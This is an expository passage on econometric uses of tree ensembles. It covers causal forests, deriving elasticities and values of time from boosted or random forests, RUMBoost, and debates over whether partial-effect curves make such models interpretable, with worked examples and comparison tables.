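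Hotel taxes illustrate the difference. Inland towns charge 1% to 3% and seaside towns charge 9% to 11%, but the data do not show which towns are by the sea. Within each group, councils set the exact rate for reasons unrelated to tourism, and each additional percentage point of tax reduces overnight stays by 2%. Seaside towns attract far more visitors whatever the tax.

A tree ensemble will predict many more stays at 10% than at 2%, and a causal reading of that part of the curve would be absurd. The average partial effect is still −2%, because it depends only on comparisons between towns with similar rates. The jump between the two groups gets no weight because it falls at a tax rate that no town charges. The estimate supports a conclusion about raising every town's tax by a point, but not about cutting the tax in seaside towns to 2%.

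When local ignorability fails, Rothenhäusler and Yu bound the bias. With $H$ for the hidden variable, $Z$ for the controls and $\rho$ for the score from the debiased estimator, the bias is at most

$$E\Big[\,\big|m(X,Z) - m(X,Z,H)\big|\cdot\big|\rho(X,Z) - \rho(X,Z,H)\big|\,\Big]$$

The first factor measures how much the hidden variable changes the expected outcome, and the second measures how much it changes the distribution of the predictor. Units for which either factor is zero add nothing to the bound, so strong confounding in a small part of the population may cause only limited bias. The bound is not very reassuring in the hotel example, where demand affects both the price and the bookings every night.

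The effects of small shifts can also be easier to estimate. Rothenhäusler and Yu prove that if the predictor is normally distributed given the controls, with constant variance, and the regression uses a rich enough set of terms, the squared error for the small shift is at most $1/(t-t')^2$ times the squared error for moving everyone from $t'$ to $t$. For a ten-unit move, that factor is one hundredth. Most of this difference arises because the ten-unit effect is a larger quantity. Under these conditions, the effect per unit of change is estimated at least as precisely from the small shift as from the larger move.

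### Forests that aim at an effect

The methods so far fit a model of the outcome and then extract an effect from it. Athey gives an example in which predicting the outcome and estimating the effect lead to different choices. A company wants to know which customers to call. Regular customers buy 90% of the time with or without a call, while occasional customers buy 10% of the time without a call and 40% of the time with one. A forest trained to predict purchases after a call ranks regular customers first, although calling them does not make them more likely to buy.

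Each tree in a causal forest, which Wager and Athey introduced in 2018, chooses splits that make the estimated treatment effects in the resulting groups as different as possible. In the customer example, it would separate regular customers, with an effect of zero, from occasional ones, with an effect of 30 percentage points. As *Precision Mental Health* (2025) explains, the estimate in a leaf is the difference between the average outcomes of the treated and untreated people in it.

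Choosing splits for large differences exaggerates those differences, because some of them are noise. Causal forests therefore usually rely on "honesty", which means that a tree uses some observations to choose its splits and others to estimate the effects in its leaves. *Leveraging machine learning to estimate individualized treatment effects in cluster-randomized trials* (2026) describes a further step for data with controls. The method subtracts from the outcome and from the treatment what the controls predict for each, and then regresses one remainder on the other:

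$$\hat\tau(x) = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(W_i - \hat e_i\big)\big(Y_i - \hat y_i\big)}{\sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\big(W_i - \hat e_i\big)^2}$$

$W_i$ is the treatment, $\hat e_i$ and $\hat y_i$ are the predicted treatment and outcome, and the weight $\alpha_i(x)$ is larger for observations that often share a leaf with $x$. The formula leaves out the method's centring step. Like the debiased estimator, the method limits the effect of errors in the two predictions.

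A causal forest does not remove confounding by unrecorded variables. *United in Currency, Divided in Growth* (2026), a study of euro adoption, notes that a causal forest "does not create exogenous variation where none exists". If the demand column were missing from the data on the hotel's four nights, a causal forest would also estimate that higher prices fill rooms.

No single method has done best in every recent comparison. The Atlantic Causal Inference Conference's 2016 competition simulated treatments and outcomes from 58 characteristics of 4,802 people, so the organisers knew the true effects. Methods based on Bayesian additive regression trees were among the most accurate. The Bayesian causal forest, which developed from these methods and is different from Wager and Athey's causal forest, fits one sum of trees for the baseline outcome and another for the treatment effect. *Dirichlet-Tree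 Allocation Priors for Bayesian Causal Forests* (2026) changed how the trees' splits are chosen, and its best version reduced the average error in 18 of 19 settings from the 2016 competition. *SurvHTE-Bench* (2026), which covers outcomes such as survival time, found that performance was "strongly context-dependent". Methods that first filled in incomplete survival times and then applied other effect estimators did well in randomised data with few incomplete records.

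The competition's simulated treatments depended only on recorded characteristics, so a method could score well without being tested on data with a hidden common cause. An economist with ordinary price data learns less from a causal forest's score on such a benchmark than from knowing why prices varied.

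## Elasticities and willingness to pay from tree ensembles

When prices vary for reasons unrelated to demand, a researcher can get an elasticity from a forest's predictions alone by raising the price 10% and dividing the percentage change in predicted sales by 10. Willingness to pay is harder to get because it depends on what would leave people equally well off, and a forest predicts only what they choose. Travel researchers have worked on this problem because planners considering a faster railway need the value of time, the amount travellers would pay to save an hour.

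### Random utility

Economists usually derive the value of time from a random utility model. Each travel option $i$ gives a traveller a utility $U_i = V_i + \varepsilon_i$, and the traveller takes the option with the highest utility. $V_i$ depends on things the researcher records, such as travel time and cost, and $\varepsilon_i$ stands for everything else. If the $\varepsilon_i$ are independent and all follow the same Gumbel distribution, which looks like a bell curve with a longer right tail, the probability of choosing option $i$ is the multinomial logit formula:

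$$P_i = \frac{e^{V_i}}{\sum_j e^{V_j}}$$

Suppose the utility of the train falls by 0.04 for each extra minute and by 0.10 for each extra euro. A traveller whose journey becomes a minute longer is exactly as well off as before if the fare falls by 0.40 euros, so an hour is worth 24 euros. In general, the value of time is a ratio of marginal utilities, the slopes of $V_i$:

$$\text{VoT}_i = \frac{\partial V_i/\partial\, \text{time}_i}{\partial V_i/\partial\, \text{cost}_i}$$

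We need the ratio because utility has no unit. Doubling every utility would change neither the choices nor the ratio. Willingness to pay for any other improvement, such as one fewer transfer, has the same denominator.

Choice probabilities can give the same ratio. If the train's time and cost enter only the train's utility, then

$$\frac{\partial P_i}{\partial\, \text{time}_i} = P_i(1-P_i)\,\frac{\partial V_i}{\partial\, \text{time}_i}$$

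The slope of the probability with respect to cost contains the same factor $P_i(1-P_i)$, which cancels when we divide. A model that predicts only probabilities might therefore seem to be enough.

### Zero divided by zero

The value of time is the ratio of the slope in travel time to the slope in cost. In a tree ensemble, both slopes are zero at almost every point, so the ratio is undefined. Finite steps avoid this, but the value of time then depends on the lengths of two steps, while an elasticity depends on only one.

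Suppose ten more minutes lower the predicted probability of taking the train by 0.10, or 0.01 per minute. The ensemble's only split near the current fare is 1.50 euros above it, and crossing that split lowers the probability by 0.05.

| Fare increase (euros) | Fall in probability | Fall per euro | Value of time (euros per hour) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 24 |
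| 4 | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 48 |

The model and the traveller are the same in every row.

One can also look directly for the fare cut that offsets ten more minutes. Suppose the ten minutes lower the probability by 0.10, while cutting the fare raises it by 0.05 at 3 euros, by another 0.05 at 5 euros, and not again until 8 euros. Any cut between 5 and 8 euros then restores the original probability, so the value of time is between 30 and 48 euros per hour. If the ten minutes had lowered the probability by 0.08 instead, no fare cut would restore it exactly.

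Averaging the slopes over many travellers, as in debiased estimation, removes the zeros, but the ratio of the average slopes can differ from the average value of time. Suppose each extra minute makes two travellers 0.01 less likely to take the train, while each extra euro lowers the probability by 0.01 for one and 0.05 for the other. Their values of time are 60 and 12 euros per hour, which average 36, but dividing the average time slope by the average cost slope gives 20. A rail operator could use the 20 to set a uniform fare cut that keeps ridership constant if trains become slower, but the average willingness to pay for speed is 36.

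### The sceptical case

Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Stated Preference for Mobility-on-Demand Transit*, argue that researchers can compute marginal effects and elasticities from a forest because these need only predictions. In their view, researchers cannot do the same for willingness to pay and consumer welfare, because these require a utility that stays constant while a person trades one thing for another, such as money for time, and a forest contains no utility.

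A planner can use a logit model to calculate what a new bus line is worth to its users. In this model, the expected utility of a traveller's best option is $\ln \sum_j e^{V_j}$, up to a constant, and dividing by the size of the cost coefficient converts it into money. A forest might correctly predict how many people would take the new bus but give no figure for how much better off they would be.

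Zhao and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on a survey of 1,163 students and staff at the University of Michigan. Each person chose seven times among driving, walking, cycling and a proposed transit service that combined buses with on-demand shuttles. The 8,141 answers were hypothetical, since the service did not exist. The table shows results from ten-fold cross-validation. The last column is the sum of the errors in the predicted market shares of the four options.

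| Model | Individual choices predicted correctly | Error in market shares |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit | 64.7% | 0.040 |
| Mixed logit | 63.1% | 0.059 |
| Neural network | 64.6% | 0.049 |
| Boosted trees | 85.0% | 0.029 |
| Random forest | 85.6% | 0.025 |

The mixed logit lets some coefficients vary from person to person. It fit the full sample much better than the multinomial logit did, but it predicted held-out answers slightly worse.

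The forest's lead of 21 percentage points is probably overstated. Zhao and colleagues assigned answers to the folds at random, so when a model predicted one of a person's answers, its training data included on average more than five of that person's other six. A deep tree can isolate a person's answers by an unusual combination of walking time, cycling time and income, and then base its prediction on that person's other choices. A fairer test would put all of a person's answers in the same fold.

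They then calculated how the share of people choosing transit changes when the service gets worse. For the forest, they changed the service variables in steps and dropped people whom a step would have moved outside the range of the data. This raised the estimated effect of a minute's wait from 0.83 to 1.16 percentage points. Dividing each effect by the effect of one more minute of transit travel converts it into minutes of travel.

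| | Multinomial logit | Mixed logit | Neural network | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of transit share to transit time | −0.89 | −0.49 | −1.28 | −1.08 |
| One transfer, in minutes of travel | 5.5 | 13.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| One extra passenger pickup | 4.2 | 8.9 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| One minute of waiting | 1.5 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Earlier research generally values a transfer at more than five minutes of travel time and finds a minute of waiting slightly worse than a minute of riding. The forest gives lower figures for both. Zhao and colleagues think the forest could still be right, since passengers of an app-based service can wait at home and may find transfers easier. They add that nobody knows the true values.

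The logit models' utility functions make it possible to calculate a willingness to pay, but the estimates have problems of their own. Dividing the driving-time coefficient by the coefficient on the daily parking charge gives about 30 dollars per hour in the multinomial logit and 15 in the mixed logit, at its average coefficients. The mixed logit also assumes that the effect of parking costs is normally distributed, with a mean of −0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.907. Taken literally, this has the absurd implication that about 31% of people would prefer to pay more for parking.

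### Several classifiers on London trips

José Ángel Martín-Baos and colleagues (2023) calculated values of time directly from the slopes of predicted probabilities. They extended a method for neural networks to boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines. Salvadé and Hillel (2024), in *RUMBoost*, object that these classifiers are not restricted to have slopes that behave like those of a utility. The predicted probability of taking the train can rise with the fare, which gives a negative value of time. The models also use every variable for every option.

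The second problem matters because it undermines the cancellation that let us work from probabilities alone. Suppose the ensemble predicts that three people drive for every one who walks, and a higher train fare changes that ratio to two to one. In a logit model where each option's utility depends only on its own attributes, the fare cannot affect this ratio. The change therefore means that the fare also affects the utility of driving or walking, so the ratio of the slopes of the train's probability no longer equals the ratio of its marginal utilities.

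Salvadé and Hillel rebuilt several of Martín-Baos and colleagues' models and compared them on more than 80,000 trips in London by members of 17,615 households. The options were walking, cycling, public transport and driving. They trained the models on the first two years of data and tested them on the third, and they kept all of a household's trips in the same cross-validation fold. The table includes their own models, which the following sections explain. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the option the traveller chose, so lower is better. The last column converts it into the geometric mean of these probabilities.

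| Model | Cross-entropy, test year | Typical probability of the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial logit, 62 parameters | 0.7085 | 49.2% |
| Deep neural network | 0.6735 | 51.0% |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.6667 | 51.3% |
| Boosted trees without restrictions (LightGBM) | 0.6537 | 52.0% |
| RUMBoost, stepped | 0.6737 | 51.0% |
| RUMBoost, smoothed | 0.6730 | 51.0% |
| RUMBoost with personal constants | 0.6626 | 51.6% |

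A tree ensemble, this time boosted trees, again predicted best, but it beat the logit by less than three percentage points of probability. The Michigan study used a different measure, so the two gaps are not directly comparable. Even so, the London data provide little support for the idea that economists lose much accuracy by using a logit.

### Trees as rules that people follow

Brathwaite, Vij and Walker (2017), in *Machine Learning Meets Microeconomics*, reply to the sceptics by questioning the utility function. In a standard logit model, people make compensatory decisions, so a low enough fare makes up for any delay. Psychologists have found that people often use cut-offs instead. For example, a commuter may refuse to cycle for more than 30 minutes, whatever the other advantages.

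The simplest such rules are conjunctive ("the rent is below 1,000 dollars and the flat is near work") or disjunctive ("the flat is near work or near a park"). Disjunctions of conjunctions are more general: an option is acceptable if it meets every requirement on at least one of several lists. For example, a commuter may consider cycling if it is dry and the ride takes at most 30 minutes, or if it is dry and the route is flat.

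Brathwaite and colleagues show that a decision tree can represent any rule of this kind. Each path from the top of the tree to a leaf is a list of requirements, and the lists that lead to the same outcome are joined by "or". A tree can also represent lists that overlap, because one can rewrite the second list as "the second but not the first". In the cycling example, the tree first checks for rain, then whether the ride takes more than 30 minutes, and if it does, whether the route is flat.

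They interpret an ensemble as a population. Smooth splits represent people who share a rule but have different cut-offs, and the separate trees of a random forest or a boosted model represent people with different rules. Bagging averages trees grown on resampled data without restricting the predictors at each split. They interpret it as uncertainty about a single rule, because its trees converge to one rule as the data grow.

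This reading is less convincing for boosting. Each boosted tree corrects the errors of the trees before it, so no single tree describes how anyone decides. Even if everyone followed the same rule, a forest would contain hundreds of different trees, because the algorithm is designed to make them differ.

If people do follow cut-offs, the zero slopes of a tree are correct, and the value of time may not exist. A commuter who rejects every ride over 30 minutes would not accept a 31-minute ride for any sum, and would pay nothing to cut a 25-minute ride to 20. On this account, trees have an economic meaning, but people do not make the trade-off that willingness to pay measures.

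Brathwaite and colleagues therefore combined the two kinds of decision. A tree determines whether a commuter considers cycling and how much they like it in general, and a logit model then predicts the choice among the remaining options. They fitted this to 1,015 commutes to work or school in San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley, with eight ways to travel. By their calculation, the combined model had a 99.91% probability of being closer to the truth than a plain logit. This figure measures fit to the data used for estimation, since the sample was too small and the estimation too slow for a test on new data. To save time, they also used only ten of more than 5,000 candidate trees.

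As the share of roads with bicycle lanes rises towards 70%, the logit predicts ever more cycling, up to about the level of the Netherlands, where 36% of trips are by bicycle. The combined model's prediction levels off at roughly the 17% to 19% of commuters who cycle in Davis, California, a city with many lanes. Brathwaite and colleagues consider the second prediction much more plausible.

However, the levelling off was built in, because Brathwaite and colleagues sorted the share of roads with lanes into three groups before fitting the trees. The highest group contains everything above 11%, so the trees treated 12% and 70% the same. Brathwaite and colleagues acknowledge that the sharp jump at 11% is partly an artifact of this grouping. The logit's unlimited growth comes from its own assumption that each additional lane adds the same amount of utility.

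The value of time in this model comes entirely from the logit part. For public transport, the combined model has a coefficient of −0.378 on time and −0.173 per dollar on cost. If the unit of time is ten minutes, the only reading that gives a plausible figure, an hour is worth about 13 dollars. The plain logit gives the same answer. The cost coefficient ranges from −0.300 to −0.053, so with the time coefficient held at its average, an hour could be worth from about 7 to 42 dollars. Neither model gives a value for driving, because the researchers left out cost after its close correlation with time produced estimates with the wrong sign.

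### Forests that can reproduce any pattern of choice

Chen, Gallego and Tang (2019), in *The Use of Binary Choice Forests to Model and Estimate Discrete Choices*, prove a connection between forests and choice theory. They study a shop whose selection from $N$ products changes over time. A discrete choice model gives the probability that a customer buys each product, or nothing, from every possible selection. A binary choice tree splits on whether particular products are on offer and ends with one choice. A binary choice forest is a weighted mixture of such trees, and each tree can represent one type of customer.

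They prove that every binary choice forest is a discrete choice model and that every discrete choice model is a binary choice forest with at most $N \cdot 2^{N-1} + 1$ trees. With ten products, the limit is 5,121 trees.

The number comes from counting free probabilities. A selection of three products has three, one for each product, since the probability of buying nothing is whatever remains. Each of the $N$ products appears in half of the $2^N$ selections, so there are $N \cdot 2^{N-1}$ free probabilities in total. A tree can represent a customer who makes any fixed choice from each selection, and every choice model is a mixture of such customers. By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture in $d$ dimensions never needs more than $d+1$ components.

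The theorem that forests can represent every choice model defines choice models very broadly. Suppose customers buy a small coffee when the shop offers small and large, but a large one when it also offers medium. A single tree can represent this by splitting on whether medium is on offer and predicting "large" if it is and "small" if not. But no ranking of the three sizes produces both choices, so these customers are not maximising any fixed utility. The models that forests can represent therefore include some in which willingness to pay has no meaning. The equivalence shows that forests are flexible enough for economics, but it does not supply the utility that Zhao and colleagues say is missing.

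Chen and colleagues also prove that if customers choose independently, a random forest's estimates converge to the true choice probabilities for any selection the shop offers often enough. For this result, each tree labels a leaf with the choice of one randomly drawn customer, because a majority vote would make unpopular products disappear from the predictions.

They used grocery sales in 31 product categories to compare forests with a multinomial logit and a Markov chain model, in which customers who cannot get a product move on to a substitute. The forest had the lowest error in 24 categories, but the margins were small. For laundry detergent, one of the largest differences, the error was 0.274 for the forest and 0.288 for the logit. For beer, it was 0.2717 and 0.2722. On bookings from five hotels, the forest did as well as or better than the other models at the three hotels with the most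 data, and slightly worse than the best model at the two with the least.

To include prices, they convert each price to a number between 0 and 1 with a decreasing function such as $e^{-p}$. A product that is not on offer counts as having an infinite price and gets 0. The effect of price is then a step function again, with zero slopes, and nothing stops the forest from predicting higher sales at a higher price. They simulated sales of ten products from a logit model with prices and measured the error in the predicted choice probabilities:

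| Customers in the data | Random forest | Logit | Linear demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.075 | 0.020 | 0.064 |
| 1,500 | 0.050 | 0.009 | 0.053 |

With 5,000 customers, the error was 0.039 for the forest and 0.005 for the logit, which had the advantage of being the true model. The gap is roughly how much the logit's assumptions reduce the error when they are right. Chen and colleagues simulated customers who violate those assumptions by comparing products pair by pair. With 20,000 of these customers and 100 different selections, the error was 0.098 for the forest and 0.145 for the logit. Chen and colleagues do not derive a willingness to pay from the forest.

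### One boosted utility per option

Salvadé and Hillel put the utility back. RUMBoost, short for "random utility models with boosting", replaces each term $\beta x$ of a logit's utility with a sum of small trees:

$$V_i = \text{constant}_i + \sum_k f_{ik}(x_{ik}), \qquad f_{ik} = \text{a sum of trees that split only on } x_{ik}$$

The train's utility depends on its time and cost and on the traveller's characteristics, but not on the cost of driving. Each tree has a single split, so the variables do not interact and a graph can show each $f_{ik}$ in full.

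The training goes as follows. All utilities start at zero, so with four options each has a probability of 0.25. Suppose that 40 of 100 travellers with a short train journey took the train, but only 10 of 100 with a long one. The starting model predicts 25 in both groups. A split on train time then gets a leaf value of

$$\frac{3}{4}\cdot\frac{40-25}{100 \times 0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.6$$

for short journeys and −0.6 for long ones. The factor of 3/4 adjusts for the fact that only differences between the four utilities matter. With a learning rate of 0.1, the train's utility goes up by 0.06 for short journeys and down by 0.06 for long ones. In the same round, the other three options get a tree each. The algorithm then recalculates the probabilities and repeats, for 1,300 rounds in the London application.

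RUMBoost also uses monotonicity constraints, which make the model's response to a variable go in only one direction. For travel time, cost and distance, the algorithm rejects any split that gives higher utility to the side with higher values of the variable. If no tree's contribution rises with the variable, their sum doesn't either. In trees with several splits, later splits could undo this order, so the algorithm also prevents later leaf values on either side of a split from crossing the midpoint between the split's two original leaf values.

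Brathwaite and colleagues had already recommended monotone trees to economists, who are unlikely to trust a model in which a higher price increases demand. The constraint rules out negative values of time, but the predicted curve is still flat at most points, so the value of time there is zero divided by zero.

In the final step, Salvadé and Hillel smooth the curves by fitting cubic pieces that join at points called knots, constrained so that each curve only rises or only falls. They choose between three and eight knots for each variable, using a criterion that rewards fit and penalises complexity. The error in the test year fell slightly after smoothing, from 0.6737 to 0.6730.

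RUMBoost closes about 65% of the gap between the logit and unrestricted boosting. It assumes the Gumbel distribution, separate utilities, no interactions and the direction of some effects, though some of these assumptions can be relaxed. A nested version, in which public transport and driving are closer substitutes for each other than for walking, lowered the error only to 0.6731. Another version lets age and travel time interact.

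### Values of time from the smoothed curves

In a linear logit, everyone has the same value of time for a given mode of travel. With RUMBoost, the value of time depends on how long the journey takes and how much it costs.

| | Earlier linear model of the same data | Smoothed RUMBoost, most common value |
|---|---|---|
| Rail | £8.73 per hour | below £1 per hour |
| Driving | £40 per hour | about £17.50 per hour |

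For rail, the distribution of values of time falls continuously up to about £5 an hour. Salvadé and Hillel attribute the lower figures to the non-linear utilities. At £1 an hour, a rail passenger would pay about 17 pence to save ten minutes. That seems very low, and the linear model's figure of £1.46 looks more reasonable. In the smoothed model, the value is £10 to £20 an hour for rail journeys of 36 minutes to an hour, and £2 to £5 for shorter ones.

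The shape of the cost curve explains much of this variation. Utility falls steeply over the first part of the cost range, then hardly changes, and drops again at about £2. The estimated value of time is low where the curve is steep, because the denominator is large, and extremely high where the curve is flat, or infinite if the slope is zero. Salvadé and Hillel show the values only where the cost slope is not zero, cap them at £100 an hour in their main chart, and drop the highest 0.1% from the distribution across travellers.

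The smoothed cost curves for public transport and driving also have only three knots each. Two of these are at the lowest and highest observed costs, so the single free knot strongly affects the denominator of every value of time. The procedure chose the knots by how well the model predicts choices, but the earlier experiments with smooth trees showed that a model can predict well and still have inaccurate slopes.

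Salvadé and Hillel refitted the stepped model to 100 bootstrap samples and found that the travel time curves kept their shape, though their scale varied, most of all for cycling and rail. They suggest that such samples could provide confidence intervals, but they report none for the value of time. Intervals matter more there than for the curves, because the value of time divides by the cost slope, and a small error in a slope near zero can change the result enormously. If cost is also related to something unrecorded, such as comfort, the ratio is not causal even when both curves fit perfectly.

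### Slopes that depend on the traveller

A model whose trees depend on the traveller's characteristics can avoid the smoothing. As a first step, Salvadé and Hillel (2024) gave each traveller a personal constant for each mode. A separate set of trees predicts these constants and can freely combine characteristics such as age and car ownership. In the London data, this version closed about 84% of the gap between the logit and unrestricted boosting, and it had lower error than both neural networks.

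The following year, Salvadé and Hillel (2025), in *Functional effects models*, extended the idea to the slopes:

$$V_{int} = g_{i0}(s_n) + \sum_m g_{im}(s_n)\, x_{intm}$$

Here $s_n$ are the characteristics of traveller $n$, $t$ indexes that traveller's choices, and $x_{intm}$ is an attribute of option $i$, such as its cost. Boosted trees or neural networks predict the constant $g_{i0}$ and the slopes $g_{im}$. Because the utility is linear in time and cost, the trees predict the slope for time directly, and there is no need to differentiate a piecewise-constant function. The value of time is the slope for time divided by the slope for cost, which can be computed without choosing a step length or knots.

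For example, suppose the trees give these slopes for the utility of the train:

| | Slope for cost −0.30 per euro (lower income) | Slope for cost −0.15 per euro (higher income) |
|---|---|---|
| Slope for time −0.04 per minute (under 30) | 8 euros per hour | 16 euros per hour |
| Slope for time −0.06 per minute (30 and over) | 12 euros per hour | 24 euros per hour |

The value of time still changes in steps, but the steps now separate groups of people, which is easier to accept than one that jumps when the fare rises by a cent.

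The mixed logit also lets slopes differ between people, but the researcher has to choose a distribution for them, and for a new person the model can predict only the average slope. The functional effects model can predict slopes for anyone whose characteristics are known, but Salvadé and Hillel assume that these characteristics capture everything that links one person's choices over time. Two people of the same age, income and car ownership therefore get the same value of time, even if one of them strongly dislikes trains.

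Tests of the models used simulated data and three real datasets with repeated choices: the London trips, the Swissmetro data on travel choices, and easySHARE, a survey dataset. In the simulation, the method recovered the true individual effects. On the large datasets of actual choices, the model that combines personal constants with RUMBoost's curves predicted best, by a small margin.

That winning model does not give personal values of time. Travellers' characteristics enter only through a constant, which drops out when we take the slope of the utility, so two travellers with the same journey time and cost have the same value of time. To get personal values, an economist would have to choose the version with personal slopes, which assumes that the effects of time and cost are linear, even if another version predicts slightly better.

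## Whether a model with known partial effects is still a black box

When trees predict each traveller's slopes, an economist has coefficients to read. Most users of forests and boosting have no such coefficients and rely on curves computed afterwards. Many of them say that these curves open the black box. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A black box is a model whose relation between inputs and output is unknown.
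2. Partial effects reveal that relation.
3. Once the relation is known, an economist can judge it against theory.
4. A tree ensemble with known partial effects is therefore no longer a black box, and its results have an economic interpretation.

Cook and colleagues make the best case for the first two steps. To them, a black box is a model that may capture useful interactions and non-linearities whose shape is hard to see. They argue that the slope of the partial dependence curve shows that shape. They compare calculating partial dependence to a 2004 field experiment in which Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers résumés, varied only the applicant's name, and counted the callbacks.

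The comparison is strong. An employer's reasons for calling an applicant are at least as hidden as the workings of a forest, but economists still learned something about employers from the résumé experiment. A model is also easier to study. Sending an employer the same résumé under two names would arouse suspicion, but a researcher can compute a forest's predictions for the same house at 100 and at 110 square metres as often as needed, and the predictions contain no noise.

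### What "black box" means

Anyone with a fitted forest can compute its prediction for any house, so its input-output relation was never literally unknown. "Unknown" must therefore mean something like "not understood", and researchers disagree about what understanding a model requires.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, defines a black box as a function that is proprietary or too complicated for any human to comprehend. Partial effects don't change a model's status under this definition. The ensemble of 500 trees that predicts household income still takes 32,000 rules to describe after someone plots its partial effects. A lender's proprietary model also stays secret unless the lender lets outsiders query it.

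Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, argues that "interpretable" has no agreed meaning and separates several ideas people use it for. The table applies them to an ensemble of 500 boosted trees, each six splits deep.

| Meaning | Requirement | Does the ensemble meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | A person can work through the whole calculation in reasonable time | No. One prediction takes up to 3,000 comparisons |
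| Decomposability | Every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation | Partly. A split is a plain statement, but a leaf value is a correction to earlier trees |
| Algorithmic transparency | We understand how the training behaves, for example whether it has a unique solution | Partly. Each step is simple, but small changes in the data can produce different trees |
| Post-hoc interpretability | We can get useful information without tracing the mechanism | Yes, for example through partial effects |

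Partial effects therefore make a model interpretable only in the post-hoc sense. Lipton points out that this is also the only sense in which people are interpretable. We can't trace how a brain reaches a decision, but we find explanations of decisions useful. This similarity supports the comparison with the résumé experiment.

Lipton also doubts that linear regression, the economist's benchmark, is automatically transparent. Nobody can grasp a regression with thousands of predictors as a whole. A regression's coefficients can also change sign with the choice of predictors. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model includes indicators for old age, infancy and weak immunity. An economist who calls a forest a black box because its partial effects depend on which other predictors are included would have to say the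 same of a regression.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Rudin writes mainly about decisions on individuals, such as parole and medical treatment, where a judge or doctor needs to know why the model gave this person this score and can't use an average. An economist who wants the average price of a square metre doesn't need the reasons for each prediction.

### What the curves leave out

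One-variable curves omit interactions. In the four-house example, this is why the curves for area and distance together overstate the model's price for house D by 30 thousand euros. Cook and colleagues warn that their method needs careful interpretation where predictors interact.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues give an idea of how much separate curves for each variable can miss. They trained boosted trees of different depths on the hourly number of bicycles rented in Washington, D.C. The ensemble of single-split trees, which has no interactions, had a typical error on new data of 0.662 in the logarithm of rentals. The error fell to 0.413 with two splits per path and to 0.395 with five. The best set of separate curves for these data therefore probably has an error about two thirds larger than the full model's. The hour of the day probably matters differently on working days and weekends,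 which a single curve for the hour cannot show.

On data about credit card clients in Taiwan, the same comparison showed almost no difference. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen client who paid. It was 0.772 for single-split trees and at most 0.776 for deeper ones. A researcher can run this check on any dataset by fitting an additive model next to the full one. The separate curves can be trusted to describe the full model only if the two models predict about equally well.

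Rudin objects more generally that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Such an explanation may also use different variables from the model. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica approximated the score with a linear model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks COMPAS may be non-linear in age and criminal history and not use race at all. Because both variables are correlated with race, a linear approximation could attribute the effects of that non-linearity to race.

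Partial dependence would have avoided this mistake, because it uses the model's own predictions rather than a simpler substitute's. If a model ignores race, its curve for race is flat. An exactly computed curve misleads a reader about the model only when the reader substitutes it for the model, as with house D.

Rudin proposes calling such results "summaries of predictions" or trends instead of explanations. The term suits partial effects well, and a defender of the black-box argument could accept it without conceding much. But a summary describes only part of a relation, and how large a part must be determined empirically, as the bicycle and credit data show.

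### Whether a plausible curve is evidence

The best support for checking a model against outside knowledge comes from cases where the model failed the check. Lipton describes a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients did die less often, but only because hospitals treated them more aggressively. Using the model to decide whom to treat first would have given these patients low priority. A doctor who sees the partial effect of asthma can spot this problem, which a test of accuracy on past patients would not reveal.

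The argument is much weaker when a curve looks right. Suppose that 90% of accurate curves look sensible to an economist, but so do 70% of wrong ones. Seeing a sensible curve then raises the probability that it is accurate from 50% to only 56%. If just 10% of wrong curves looked sensible, the probability would rise to 90%. A sensible curve is therefore stronger evidence when the theory rules out more shapes.

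House prices offer examples of both. Cook and colleagues reproduce counts from a survey of earlier house price studies:

| Predictor | Estimates | Positive | Negative | Not significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 69 | 62 | 4 | 3 |
| Age | 78 | 7 | 63 | 8 |
| Bedrooms | 40 | 21 | 9 | 10 |
| Distance | 15 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Predicted prices should rise with floor area, so checking that they do is a real test of the model, though an easy one. Comparing the distance curve with the literature doesn't test the model, because any result would agree with a third of the literature.

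People are also good at explaining curves once they have seen them. In the Ames data, the support vector machine's predicted price falls with age for most houses but rises by 0.1% to 0.2% a year beyond about 110 years. Period charm could explain the rise, but repair costs could have explained a continued fall. In Boise, the boosted model for 2019 valued a new house 20% above a similar one built in 2010, while the model for 2021 gave new houses no premium or even a discount. Cook and colleagues say that the reason is not obvious and suggest that more buyers in 2021 may have planned to renovate. This is a reasonable hypothesis that data on renovations could test, but the curve can't count as evidence for it because the hypothesis was made up to fit the curve.

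An economist can protect against this by writing down the expected sign or shape before fitting the model. Building the theory into the model does not give the same protection, because a curve that can only rise provides no evidence that the true relation rises. Yang and colleagues forced a model of simulated credit approvals to respond to mortgage size and to credit utilisation in one direction only. The curves became smoother and easier to read, and the AUC stayed at about 0.754. The unchanged AUC is weak evidence that the constraint does no harm, but it also means that these data cannot be used to distinguish the constrained curves from the jagged ones.

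### A test case from Portuguese wages

*TWICE* (Bakirov, Del Prato and Zacchia, 2026) applies the whole argument to wages. Labour economists usually split wages into a worker part and a firm part by following people who change jobs. The results are noisy when few people move, and they don't show which features of a firm go with high pay. *TWICE* instead predicts the logarithm of hourly wages from recorded characteristics. For workers these include age, education, occupation and tenure (time with the firm), and for firms size, revenue per worker, finances, sector and region.

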